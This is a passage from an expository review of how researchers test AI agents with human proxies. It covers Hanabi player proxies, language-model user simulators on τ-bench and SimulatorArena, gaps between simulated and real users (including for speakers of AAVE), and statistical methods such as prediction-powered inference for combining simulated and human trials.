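The players recorded for the challenge all used the H-Group conventions, a written system that members of the Hanab Live community teach one another. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that players combine the system's techniques in different ways, so the recordings still contain a variety of styles. But a person who has never learned the conventions may read the same hint differently. Fukushima and colleagues, who used games from the same site, say that these games aren't a sample of casual play.

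Members of this community can coordinate well even with near strangers. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* found that, in its sample, pairs with only one recorded game together failed about 24 percentage points less often than expected from the literal meaning of their hints. The proxies are therefore a reasonable model of a new partner from this community, but not of new partners in general.

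Some of the recorded players may be bots. Known bots played in 457 of the 1,055 usable games from a set of recent two-player games that Fukushima and colleagues collected from the site in February 2026. The share may have been lower when the challenge's games were recorded, but outsiders can't check because the released games don't identify the players.

An experiment with DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, suggests that knowing the conventions helps in two-player games. When Dizdarević and colleagues added a description of the basic H-Group conventions to the model's instructions, its two-player score with the proxies rose from 5.4 to 9.9. Its three-player score hardly changed, from 14.4 to 14.6. Each score comes from only 100 games. The published three-player instructions also swap the numbers of hint tokens and lives, which may have lowered the model's three-player scores.

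The 2022 trial shows how different the results can be for different groups of people. These are the average scores by the participants' own description of their skill, leaving out the two newcomers:

| Participants | With a human expert | With the best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

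Experts did best with another expert and worst with the best response, while beginners had the reverse order. The groups are small, and the two agents were nearly tied among beginners. But the results with a human expert as partner differ too much between the groups for chance to be a likely explanation. An agent that learned to play like a Hanab Live expert might do very well with the challenge's proxies and still be a poor partner for a beginner.

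## Language models as simulated users

Developers of customer-service agents, tutors and coding assistants also need to know how well their systems will work with people, and their trials with people are just as slow. Many use a user simulator, which is a human proxy for conversation. They give a language model a goal and some facts, tell it to act as the user, and have it talk to the agent being tested. A program or another language model then scores the result. The language model plays the human here, unlike DeepSeek-R1, which played Hanabi as the agent under test.

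User simulators are older than today's language models. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) describes some that followed hand-written rules and others that learned from recorded conversations. It also warns that a dialogue system fitted too closely to one simulator may fail with another simulator or with people.

### A customer made from a prompt

τ-bench (tau-bench) is a widely used test of this kind. In one of its 115 retail tasks, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a backlight, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent can look up and change orders, but it has to learn the customer's wishes from the conversation. It succeeds if the shop's database ends up exactly as it should and the agent's messages contain all the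 information that the task requires.

Unlike a cloned cook, a simulated customer has information that its partner can't see, and it remembers the conversation. It writes message yₜ with probability

π(yₜ | I, hₜ)

Here hₜ is the conversation so far and I is the customer's private information, such as the wish to keep the old keyboard if no clicky one is available. The simulator controls when the agent learns I. The agent's job is easier if a simulator lists every wish in its first message than if a person mentions the thermostat only at the end.

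Unlike a cloned cook, which researchers fit to recorded players, a prompted language model usually hasn't been fitted to the customers it represents. It has learned from a huge amount of human writing, so a developer can move it to a new task just by writing a new prompt. The drawback, as *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) points out, is that these models originally learned to be assistants. When told to act as students, they wrote long, polite messages that spelled out their reasoning.

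The coupling bound used for Overcooked doesn't help here because two people almost never write exactly the same message. A simulator can give an accurate score only if most of the ways it differs from people don't affect the outcome, and researchers can check this only by running the same tasks with people.

### The same retail tasks with people

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, did this for τ-bench. The agent was always GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They first varied the language model that played the customer and ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each:

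| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The same agent gained almost 9 percentage points when the simulated customer changed. Part of the gain may have come from newer models having seen the public benchmark in training. Whatever the reason, two developers who use different simulators can't compare their agents' scores directly. In *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) ask anyone who relies on simulated people to check the simulator against human evidence or report how the conclusions change with a different one.

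To compare simulated users with people, Seshadri and colleagues ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They grouped the tasks by number of successes, from zero to five, and picked three from each of the six groups. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer. Each received written instructions for four of the 18 tasks and chatted with the agent.

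The agent's average success rate was 50% with the simulated customer, by design, and 45.2% with participants in the United States. The average gap was only about 5 points because larger errors at individual difficulty levels partly canceled out. The simulator understated the agent's success on the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded in simulation but succeeded with 30.8% of people. It overstated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks, where the rate was 60% in simulation and 39.0% with people.

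To summarize such errors, the researchers used a calibration error:

Error = Σ wᵢ · |sᵢ(people) − sᵢ(simulator)|

Here sᵢ is the agent's success rate at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the conversations with people. The absolute value keeps errors in opposite directions from canceling. For the United States, the result was 15.1 points. Subtracting 5 points from every simulated score, a crude statistical correction with human data, would fix the average but leave most of this error.

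Some of the error probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to measure the simulated success rate. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five runs about a third of the time, which puts it in the 0% level. If true success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, tasks with no successes in five runs would succeed about 14% of the time in new runs with the same simulator. Under that assumption, even a perfect simulator would show a calibration error of almost 9 points.

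This effect could account for nearly half of the gap on the hardest tasks. It explains little of the error at the 60% level, where new runs in the same example would succeed 57% of the time, compared with 39% for people. The evidence that simulation overstates success on moderately difficult tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that it understates success on hard ones, although each level contains only three tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, another comparison from 2026, also found that simulated users inflate success rates, and described them as an "easy mode" for agents.

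### Which people does the simulator represent?

Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for each combination of age and dialect or country, except for the oldest speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), of whom they found only 22. Their American participants were White people who mostly spoke Standard American English and Black people who mostly spoke AAVE, by their own description. These were the results for each group:

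| Participants | Age | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, Standard American English | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| US, Standard American English | 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| US, AAVE | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| US, AAVE | 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
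| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of AAVE speakers. The simulated average of 50% was almost exactly right for Standard American English speakers but about 11 points too high for AAVE speakers. The calibration error was 11.7 for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Both groups did the same tasks at the same difficulty levels, so how the researchers sorted the tasks can't easily explain this difference.

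The difference in success remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < .001). It was largest among the oldest participants, at 19 points, but the groups compared were small. The trial can't separate dialect from other differences between its White and Black participants, because it recruited no Black speakers of Standard American English and no White speakers of AAVE. Success rates did not differ significantly between the countries.

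A designer who tests only with the simulator could miss a valuable improvement. If a new version of the agent understood AAVE speakers better but treated everyone else as before, its simulated score might not change.

The simulated customers wrote about as many messages as people did, and of about the same length. But they used polite phrases such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions in 18.8%, compared with 9.8%. Nigerian participants asked questions in 4.3% of their turns.

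Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations from each group. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and about 24% of those with people. They blamed the user alone for 40% of the failures with simulated customers and 62% of those with people. A developer who studied the simulated failures would look for mistakes in the agent's actions, but having the agent check that it has understood the customer might help more.

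But the participants were also playing a role. Someone who has just read about an unwanted keyboard is more likely to forget a detail than someone who owns it. The paid participants may therefore have made more mistakes than real customers would, so the trial gives only a rough estimate of how much the simulated users differ from the shop's customers.

The researchers tried to fix the simulator by telling it to be polite only once or twice per conversation. The calibration error fell by about 5 points for AAVE speakers and 6 for Indian participants, but rose by 2 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a name and a home city lowered the error by 8 points for India but raised it by 9 for Kenya. With the politeness instruction, 11 of the 18 tasks also moved to a different difficulty level. With so few tasks and runs, some of these changes are probably due to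 chance.

The trial used only one agent, so it tests whether simulated and real customers produce similar scores, but not whether they rank agents the same way. If simulated customers made the same errors with every agent, developers could still use them to choose between agents.

### A simulated user that approves everything

Simulators can also distort comparisons between agents. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu et al., 2026) describes a real user who asked for a YouTube channel package with a name, logo, description and banner. The researchers had a simulated version of this user make the request to two agents, neither of which had a working image generator. One agent drew the logo and banner in code and delivered two image files. The other delivered only prompts for the user to paste into an image generator elsewhere. The simulated user called both results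 "perfect".

If satisfaction is part of the score, this simulated user won't rate an agent any higher for doing the work. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* likewise found that simulated feedback was uniformly positive, while people expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to. τ-bench avoids this problem by checking the final state of the shop's database, but a logo or a website has no single correct final state to check against.

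Zhou and colleagues propose to judge a simulator at three levels. It should help to rank agents correctly, its users should behave like real users as a group, and each simulated user should keep the goal, requirements and personality of the person it represents. The researchers then asked whether existing tests of simulators detect failures at these levels. They replayed real sessions with a simulator and built ten defects into it on purpose:

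| Level | Defects added to the simulator |
|---|---|
| Comparing agents | Favors one agent; stays critical however good the work is |
| Users as a group | Approves broken work; stops too early; states all requirements at the start |
| Individual users | Pursues a different goal; drops requirements; changes writing style; debugs the agent's code; switches language |

Each defective replay had a matching replay without the defect, from the same session and with the same agent. Zhou and colleagues counted a defect as detected if at least one measure in a test suite gave the defective replays reliably lower scores. They adapted three existing suites. The suites from SimulatorArena and SWE-Together, a benchmark for coding agents, each detected six defects, and the one from VISTA, a toolkit for simulating users, detected five. All three missed the defect in which the simulator favored one agent,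 even though that defect changed the agents' scores and ranks.

Some measures even gave defective users higher scores than normal ones. In one test, every user in the defective group had instructions to approve broken work, and a user who approves everything is easy to mistake for a consistent one. VISTA's best measure gave the normal group the higher score in only about 1% of comparisons.

The researchers' own suite detected all ten defects, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose the defects and designed the suite after seeing where the others failed. Detecting a defect from averages over many conversations is also much easier than identifying a single bad conversation. In a test with the five defects in individual users, a filter strict enough to let through only 5% of defective replays kept just 10% of the normal ones, compared with the 5% that random selection would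 have kept.

Their measures of group behavior were also incomplete. The normal simulator talked longer than real users do, so cutting its sessions short made it look more realistic on these measures, even though the simulated users then had less chance to inspect the work and ask for corrections.

An average can also look right when an individual replay is wrong. One real user chose to make a channel about alternate history, but the simulated version chose internet mysteries and ordered a matching logo and banner. This replay still received full marks on VISTA's measure of goal consistency and SWE-Together's measure of intent.

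### Can simulated users rank assistants?

SimulatorArena, which tests realism, ratings and rankings, offers more encouraging evidence. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which 107 people solved math problems with an AI tutor or wrote a document with an AI assistant. Nine language models served as the assistant, and people rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers then used GPT-4o to simulate the user and another copy of it to rate the simulated conversations.

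The simulator also received profiles of the real users, which GPT-4o extracted from the recorded conversations. A profile could describe what a student already understood, what kind of document a writer wanted, or how someone wrote and responded to feedback. Tutoring messages averaged 15.5 words from people, 87.6 from a simulator with only a basic prompt, and 23.5 from one with a profile of the user's interaction style.

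The headline result is a rank correlation of 0.77 with human ratings in tutoring and 0.70 in document creation. These figures cover 27 groups of conversations, each with one assistant and one level of difficulty or type of document. A simulator can earn part of this correlation by reproducing the lower ratings that people give on harder problems, which doesn't help a developer choose an assistant. The results for the nine assistants alone are quite different:

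| Simulator | Tutoring, 27 groups | Tutoring, 9 assistants | Documents, 27 groups | Documents, 9 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Reasons before each message | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Reasons, with interaction style | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Reasons, with full profile | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

In tutoring, all four simulators ranked the assistants much as people did. The highest correlation, 0.97, came from a simulator without a profile, which differed from the human ranking only by swapping two pairs of adjacent assistants. Adding profiles for realism therefore did not improve the ranking, though the differences between the correlations are too small to show that profiles made it worse.

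In document creation, none of the four simulators ranked the assistants well, partly because people rated seven of the nine almost equally, with averages between 8.45 and 8.82. The other two, both small models, averaged 7.45 and 5.92. For the simulator with a full profile, the correlation calculated from ratings instead of ranks was 0.93, but this mostly reflects the gap between the two weak models and the rest. As in Overcooked, the proxy could detect a large difference but could not order near-ties as people did.

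The language model that rates the conversations also makes errors. Its ratings of the real tutoring conversations had a correlation of 0.83 with people's ratings across the 27 groups, so even a simulator that wrote exactly what people write might not have scored much above 0.77.

The profiles may also have made the agreement look better than it would be for a new assistant. Dou and colleagues took each profile from a conversation with the assistant they were about to test, and a developer with a new assistant has no such conversations. If a poor tutor frustrated a student, the profile could describe the student as easily frustrated, and the simulated student would then be harder to please. Zhou and colleagues include this in their list of ten defects. When Dou and colleagues later compared 18 assistants, they avoided this problem by using the same set of profiles for all of them.

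Simulated users can produce good rankings even if their scores are inaccurate. In that later comparison, 84% of GPT-4 Turbo's simulated students reached the correct answer, compared with 65% of its human students in the original trial. The problems were not identical, but they had almost the same mix of difficulty levels.

Zhou and colleagues provide another test of rankings, with nine agents and six simulators. The simulators replayed 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on websites, games and other products. All scores run from 0 to 100:

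| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Similarity to users as a group | Fidelity to individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

τ²-bench is a successor to τ-bench, and MIMESIS-9B is a smaller model that its developers trained to act as a user. The SimulatorArena simulator had the best ranking score. Nine agents form 36 pairs, and its Kendall coefficient of 0.67 means that it ordered 30 of them as the reference ranking did. The Sonnet 5 simulator was more realistic at both other levels but ordered only 26 pairs the same way. Across the six simulators, the ranking score had almost no rank correlation with similarity to users as a group (−0.06) and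 a moderate one with fidelity to individuals (0.49). Six simulators are too few to establish either figure, but a developer clearly can't assume that the most realistic one will rank agents best.

The reference ranking also depends partly on a language model, which labeled how users reacted in about 1,000 other real sessions per agent, for example whether they accepted or corrected the work. The same model labeled the simulated users' reactions. If it mislabels polite criticism as approval, it can make the same mistake for real and simulated users, and the two rankings will agree more than they should.

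### Digital twins of shoppers

*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated users with the specific people they represented. Forty people completed two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. The researchers then built a "digital twin" of each person, a language model given that person's background and traits, and had it repeat the tasks in a web browser.

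The twins took about as many turns as their human counterparts and usually made the same decision about whether to buy something. The F1 score for this decision was 0.9, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of predicted purchases that were real with the share of real purchases that the twins predicted. But it can be high simply because most sessions end in a purchase. If people bought something in 82% of the sessions, a program that always buys would also reach 0.9.

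The details matched much less well. Only about 2% of the twins chose the same product as their human counterpart, and the similarity between their sequences of actions was below 0.2. This may not matter when testing the assistant, since two customers can buy different monitors and both be satisfied. The twins' ratings were close to people's on more objective questions, such as whether the assistant's answers were relevant. However, the twins reported lower satisfaction than people did, yet a stronger preference for the assistant over ordinary search.

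The experiment tests realism and, through the questionnaire, whether the twins' ratings agree with people's. It can't test whether they would rank assistants the same way, because it includes only one assistant. The twins seem most useful for finding irrelevant or incoherent answers, and least useful for predicting whether people will like the assistant or what they will buy.

### Does fitting to real conversations help?

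Researchers can try to improve a prompted simulator by adding information from real conversations to its prompt or by training the model on those conversations.

*RealUserSim* (2026) takes the first approach, using 7,275 behavioral profiles extracted from more than 14,000 conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats with language models. Each profile contains personal characteristics, instructions for how to behave and examples of the user's messages, according to *CUEing User Simulators* (2026). On 600 conversations, the profiles raised the share of matching behavior from 24.2% to 45.3%. When the instructions were hand-written instead, the models exaggerated them. A simulator told to be impatient, for instance, might be rude in every message.

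With these profiles, agents' success on τ-bench fell by an average of 3.2% to 3.5%. A fall is consistent with the trial by Seshadri and colleagues, in which people in most groups had less success than the simulator. But RealUserSim's evidence concerns realism, and the lower scores are more accurate only if the same agents also score lower with real people on the same tasks. The lower average also doesn't show whether the agents' ranking is closer to their ranking with real people.

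*CUEing User Simulators* learns a compact numerical description of each user, much as GAMMA does for styles of cooking, and turns it into instructions for a prompted model. Changing the numbers lets the simulator produce users who weren't in the recordings.

Training the model itself has had mixed results. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) divided each task into smaller goals and recorded when users revealed them. Prompted simulators revealed too much in the first message and then repeated themselves, while real users were much more concise, at 34 words per goal. Most of the simulators trained on conversations tended to stray from the script, so between 18.6% and 50.5% of their turns revealed nothing about the task, compared with 6.9% for people. UserLM-2.0, a model built for the user's role, came closest to real conversations and had revealed 90%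 of the goals by the end.

The same excess of information can make an agent look better than it is. If people reveal half of their wishes at the start and a simulator reveals nearly all of them, the simulator is a poor test of whether the agent asks good questions. But a simulator that leaves out a wish can make a good agent fail. Training a simulator may stop it from revealing too much at the start but cause it to leave out wishes.

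In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), an assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from human data beat one trained with the simplest prompted simulator in 63.9% of comparisons on requests from real conversations. It also beat assistants trained with more realistic prompted simulators. This resembles the 2019 Overcooked result for agents trained with a human model, but it doesn't test whether simulators can replace people when scoring assistants.

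The comparison by Zhou and colleagues does include scoring, and the trained simulator, MIMESIS-9B, was the worst at ranking agents. This is weak evidence against training because, unlike the other simulators, MIMESIS-9B couldn't see the files the agents produced. It received only their messages, so it couldn't check whether a website or logo was good.

Realism tests can't show whether fitting a simulator to recorded conversations improves its agreement with people's scores. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares simulated and real dialogues on eight features, including length, emotion, feedback and errors. A trained simulator could match all eight distributions and still approve work from an agent that people would score poorly. Recorded users were also reacting to the assistants of their time. Someone who learned to write short, simple requests for a weak model in 2023 may write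 quite differently to a stronger one, so a simulator fitted to old conversations is subject to the same distribution shift as a cloned cook paired with an unfamiliar agent.

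## Combining a proxy with a small number of human trials

A designer who doesn't fully trust a proxy can still use it to reduce the number of people needed for a human trial. Statistical methods can combine many simulated games with a few real ones to produce an estimate that is right on average, even if the proxy is poor. The size of the reduction depends on how well the proxy predicts which people or games will score higher. A single cook model trained to imitate human players makes the same prediction for every person, so it may not reduce the number needed at all.

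### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose two agents' average scores with people differ by 10 points, and the scores with either agent have a standard deviation of 40. If each person plays one game with one agent, the trial needs this many people per agent:

n = 2σ² · (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

σ is the standard deviation and Δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that the trial will detect the difference four times out of five. The result is about 250 people per agent, or 500 in total. At the $11 per person that Zhang and colleagues paid, the comparison would cost about $5,500. A 5-point difference would take four times as many people. With 20 people per agent, as in the 2019 trial, one game each would give 80% power only for differences of about 35 points.

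In a within-person design, each person plays with both agents. People who cook well tend to score well with either one, and comparing each person's two scores removes much of this variation. If the two scores have correlation r, the trial needs about 250 · (1 − r) people in total:

| Design | Correlation between a person's two scores | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| Each person meets one agent | – | 500 |
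| Each person meets both | 0 | 250 |
| Each person meets both | 0.5 | 125 |
| Each person meets both | 0.8 | 50 |

The order in which each person plays with the agents has to be random, because people improve with practice. Even with a random order, someone who has learned to stay out of a rigid agent's way may do the same with a flexible agent afterward, which hides part of the difference between the agents. If the claim is about people's first meeting with an agent, a person's second game, even with a different agent, is weaker evidence than their first.

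Having each person play several games also reduces the number of people needed. If half of the variance comes from differences between people and half from chance within games, averaging four games per person lowers the requirement from 250 to about 160 people per agent. Extra games can't lower it below about 125, because the differences between people remain.

### Adding simulated games to real ones

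Prediction-powered inference combines a few real measurements with many predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for fields such as astronomy and ecology, where a program can label far more data than experts can check.

To apply it to a coordination agent, call each possible game a case. Some features of a case are known in advance, such as the kitchen, the starting positions or the person's time in a practice round. The proxy predicts the score from these features, for example by averaging many simulated games. The estimate of the agent's average score with people is then:

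Estimate = (1/N) · Σ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) · Σ [yᵢ − f(xᵢ)]

In this formula, f is the predicted score, N is the number of cases that only the proxy played, n is the number that people played, and yᵢ is the human score in case i. Suppose the predictions average 150 points over 10,000 simulated cases. In the 50 cases that people played, the human scores averaged 120 and the predictions averaged 145. The correction is −25, so the estimate is 125, which is higher than the human average of 120 because the 50 cases were slightly harder than usual.

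The estimate is right on average, however wrong the proxy is, if the human cases are a random sample from the same population as the simulated ones and the predictions do not depend on the human scores used for the correction. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses the second condition. A designer with too little data to fit a separate predictor can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which fits the predictor to part of the sample, predicts the rest, and repeats this until it has predicted every part.

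If the two sets of cases are independent, the variance of the estimate is:

Variance = σ_f² / N + σ_(y−f)² / n

The first term shrinks toward zero as the designer adds simulated cases. The second depends on how much the prediction errors vary, not on how large they are, so a proxy that was exactly 60 points too high in every case would not increase it.

Plain prediction-powered inference can be worse than ignoring the proxy. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply the predictions by a weight, which they estimate from the data. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the proxy. With the best weight and a very large number of simulated cases, the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate, is about:

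Standard error = σ · √(1 − ρ²) / √n

ρ is the correlation between the predictions and the human scores across cases. For 50 people and a standard deviation of 40 points:

| Correlation ρ | Standard error | People needed for the same precision without a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 points | 50 |
| 0.3 | 5.4 points | 55 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 points | 67 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 points | 139 |

Without the weight, a proxy would raise the standard error to 6.7 points if its predictions had a correlation of 0.3 with the human scores and varied as much as those scores. The weight prevents this in large samples, but an estimate of the weight from only 10 or 20 people is unreliable.

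The proxy also needs inputs for each simulated case. Kitchens and starting positions are easy to generate, but if the predictions depend on people's experience or speed, the designer needs this information about many people who never play. With data on 50 such people in addition to the 50 who play, a correlation of 0.8 between predictions and results would lower the standard error only to 4.7 points.

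Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn these formulas into a rule of thumb for planning a study: the number of people needed falls by about ρ². For the 10-point comparison, assuming that a person's scores with the two agents have a correlation of 0.5, the totals are roughly:

| Design | No proxy | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person meets one agent | 500 | 460 | 180 |
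| Each person meets both | 125 | 115 | 45 |

Switching to a within-person design reduces the number of participants needed here more than adding an excellent proxy does. The two savings can be combined, but in the bottom row ρ is the correlation between the actual and predicted differences between a person's two scores. A proxy that identifies good cooks may predict both scores well without predicting which agent suits that person better.

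### Predictions that help and predictions that don't

In a trial with one kitchen and fixed starting positions, a single cloned cook predicts the same score for every participant. The prediction then cancels out of the formula, leaving the ordinary average of the human scores. Adding more simulated games would therefore leave the standard error at 5.7 points. Running a separate simulated game for each participant doesn't help either, because chance differences between those games are unrelated to the participants.

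Some kitchens allow higher scores than others, and a proxy can predict these differences in a trial that uses several kitchens. But a designer can remove this source of error without a proxy by assigning a fixed number of people to each kitchen (stratified sampling). *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) found that the gains from stratified sampling add to those from automatic scores. In this trial, a proxy could add to the gains from stratified sampling only if its predictions varied within a kitchen.

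Prediction-powered inference resembles an older technique called control variates, which corrects a noisy result with a related quantity whose average is known. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) gives the general form as:

v̂ = v − c · (w − ω)

Here v is the result of a game, w is the related quantity, ω is its known average, and c is a weight. If w measures luck, the correction lowers the results of lucky games and raises those of unlucky ones.

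Poker shows how much this can reduce the number of human trials. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a match in which four professionals played 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico. The program lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. The paper's method, also called AIVAT, estimates how much each card and each random choice by the program changed the program's expected winnings, then removes that luck from the result. This can reduce the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten. Bad estimates make the method less useful but don't bias the result, and it needs no model of how the human opponents choose their actions.

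Hanabi also has luck in the deal, so even a single fixed proxy could help. The agent could play each shuffle many times with the proxy to estimate how easy it is, and the designer could then adjust the human scores for that. This might save far fewer human games than in poker, and the number would depend on whether the same shuffles are easy for the proxy and for people. The standard Overcooked kitchens have no random deal, so there is less luck to remove.

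Evaluations of written text have gained much less. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) combined automatic scores with human judgments of summaries and answers to questions, and saved only 7% to 13% of the cost. One automatic score ranked question-answering systems much as people did, but its correlation with human judgment of individual answers from one system was only 0.31. A good rank correlation across agents, like those for simulated students in SimulatorArena, therefore can't be used as ρ in the formulas above.

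Noise in the human scores also limits how much a proxy can help. When Chaganty and colleagues collected ratings of the overall quality of summaries, ratings of the same summary varied about as much as the average ratings of different summaries. Even a perfect automatic score could therefore have reduced the number of ratings needed by at most half. Similarly, if chance accounts for half of the variance in a cooking game's scores, a proxy that predicted every person's expected score exactly would have a correlation of only 0.71 with the scores of single games.

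### Corrections for robots and simulated users

No published study appears to have used prediction-powered inference to score coordination agents with a human proxy. The closest application is in robotics. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items and similar objects. The study paired real trials on 60 objects with simulated trials on 3D models of the same objects, then added simulated trials on up to 700 other objects.

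The real and simulated scores had an average correlation of 0.72, and the method saved over 25% of the real trials. For another control program, with a correlation of 0.59, it saved over 20%. Under the rule of thumb, the savings would have been about 52% and 35%. They were probably smaller because Badithela and colleagues used wider confidence intervals that are valid for any sample size, and did not tune the weight on the predictions.

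The second control program started from four positions, one of them harder than the rest. When the researchers left out the hard position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the simulation saved no trials. Apparently the simulation predicted that the hard position would be harder, but not which objects would cause trouble from the easy ones. Stratified sampling by position might have achieved much of the same saving without a simulator.

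Simulated customers are a more promising case than cloned cooks, because even one simulator makes different predictions for different tasks. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people and 31 simulators worked through the same 165 tasks from τ-bench. A developer could simulate all the tasks in a set like this, have people do a random sample of them, and use the human results to correct the simulated average. The number of human trials saved would depend on whether the tasks that fail in simulation also tend to fail with people.

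*PRISM-X* (2026) gave each simulated user one participant's demographic details and self-description, then had it rank the same four language models. In one version, the simulated user judged the participant's real conversations. This could reduce the number of human rankings needed, but people still have to hold the conversations. In the other version, the simulated user talked to the models itself, so it could also make predictions for people who never took part.

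Researchers who simulate survey respondents are working on similar corrections. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), which uses simulated personas to inform product decisions, cites work on making survey simulations valid with limited human data and on estimation with imperfect personas. Survey answers are easier to simulate than gameplay because a respondent doesn't have to react to an agent's moves.

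### Why a correction may fail for the next agent

The correction in prediction-powered inference applies only to the agent that people played with. In the Counter Circuit trial by Yu and colleagues, the proxy score was about 24 points too low for MEP but about 48 too low for HSP. If people had played only with MEP, a designer might have added the same 24 points to HSP's proxy score. Adding the same number to every proxy score doesn't change the ranking, so HSP would still have ranked just below MEP, although people scored about 21 points more with HSP.

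Medical researchers have long faced this problem with surrogate endpoints. These are measurements, such as blood pressure or tumor size, used in place of outcomes that matter to patients, such as survival. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of death, so doctors expected drugs that suppress these beats to save lives. In the late 1980s, researchers tested such drugs in more than 1,700 patients and found that the drugs increased deaths.

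Correlation with the outcome is therefore not enough. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls for evidence at two levels. At the individual level, patients with better surrogate values should have better outcomes. At the trial level, treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate should have a larger effect on the outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that surrogates usually meet the first condition but more rarely meet the second.

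In tests of coordination agents, each agent is a treatment. Individual-level evidence shows whether the proxy predicts which people or games score higher with the same agent, which determines how far prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of human participants needed. Trial-level evidence shows whether differences between agents when paired with the proxy predict the differences when they are paired with people, and so whether the proxy can be used to choose between agents. A single cloned cook could in principle rank agents perfectly without reducing the number of participants a trial needs, while a model that predicts each person's skill could greatly reduce that number but rank agents badly.

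The statistician Prentice's definition is stricter still. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* explains that the surrogate must fully capture the treatment's effect on the outcome, and calls this standard probably unrealistic. For a proxy, it would mean that once we know an agent's proxy score, nothing else about the agent helps us predict its score with people. A proxy fails this standard if people step aside for an agent that blocks corridors and the proxy doesn't, because knowing that the agent blocks corridors would then help us predict its score with people.

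Trial-level evidence is hard to get because it requires many trials that measured both the surrogate and the real outcome. Even medical authorities often do without it. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* looked at 37 surrogate endpoints in cancer appraisals by NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England. The appraisals explicitly reported a measure of association for only six. For a proxy, each agent tested with people adds one data point of this kind, however many people play with it.

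A proxy's scores can correlate perfectly with real scores across agents and still be too high or too low. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, recommends a form of the intraclass correlation that measures absolute agreement between simulated and real success rates, with a minimum of 0.70. In the earlier example, where a proxy ranks three agents correctly but overrates them all (160, 120 and 80 instead of 110, 90 and 70), the ordinary correlation is 1, but this measure is only 0.58. It suits claims about score levels but would be too strict for claims about ranking.

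### A procedure for testing with both

A designer with, say, 40 versions of an agent could proceed as follows:

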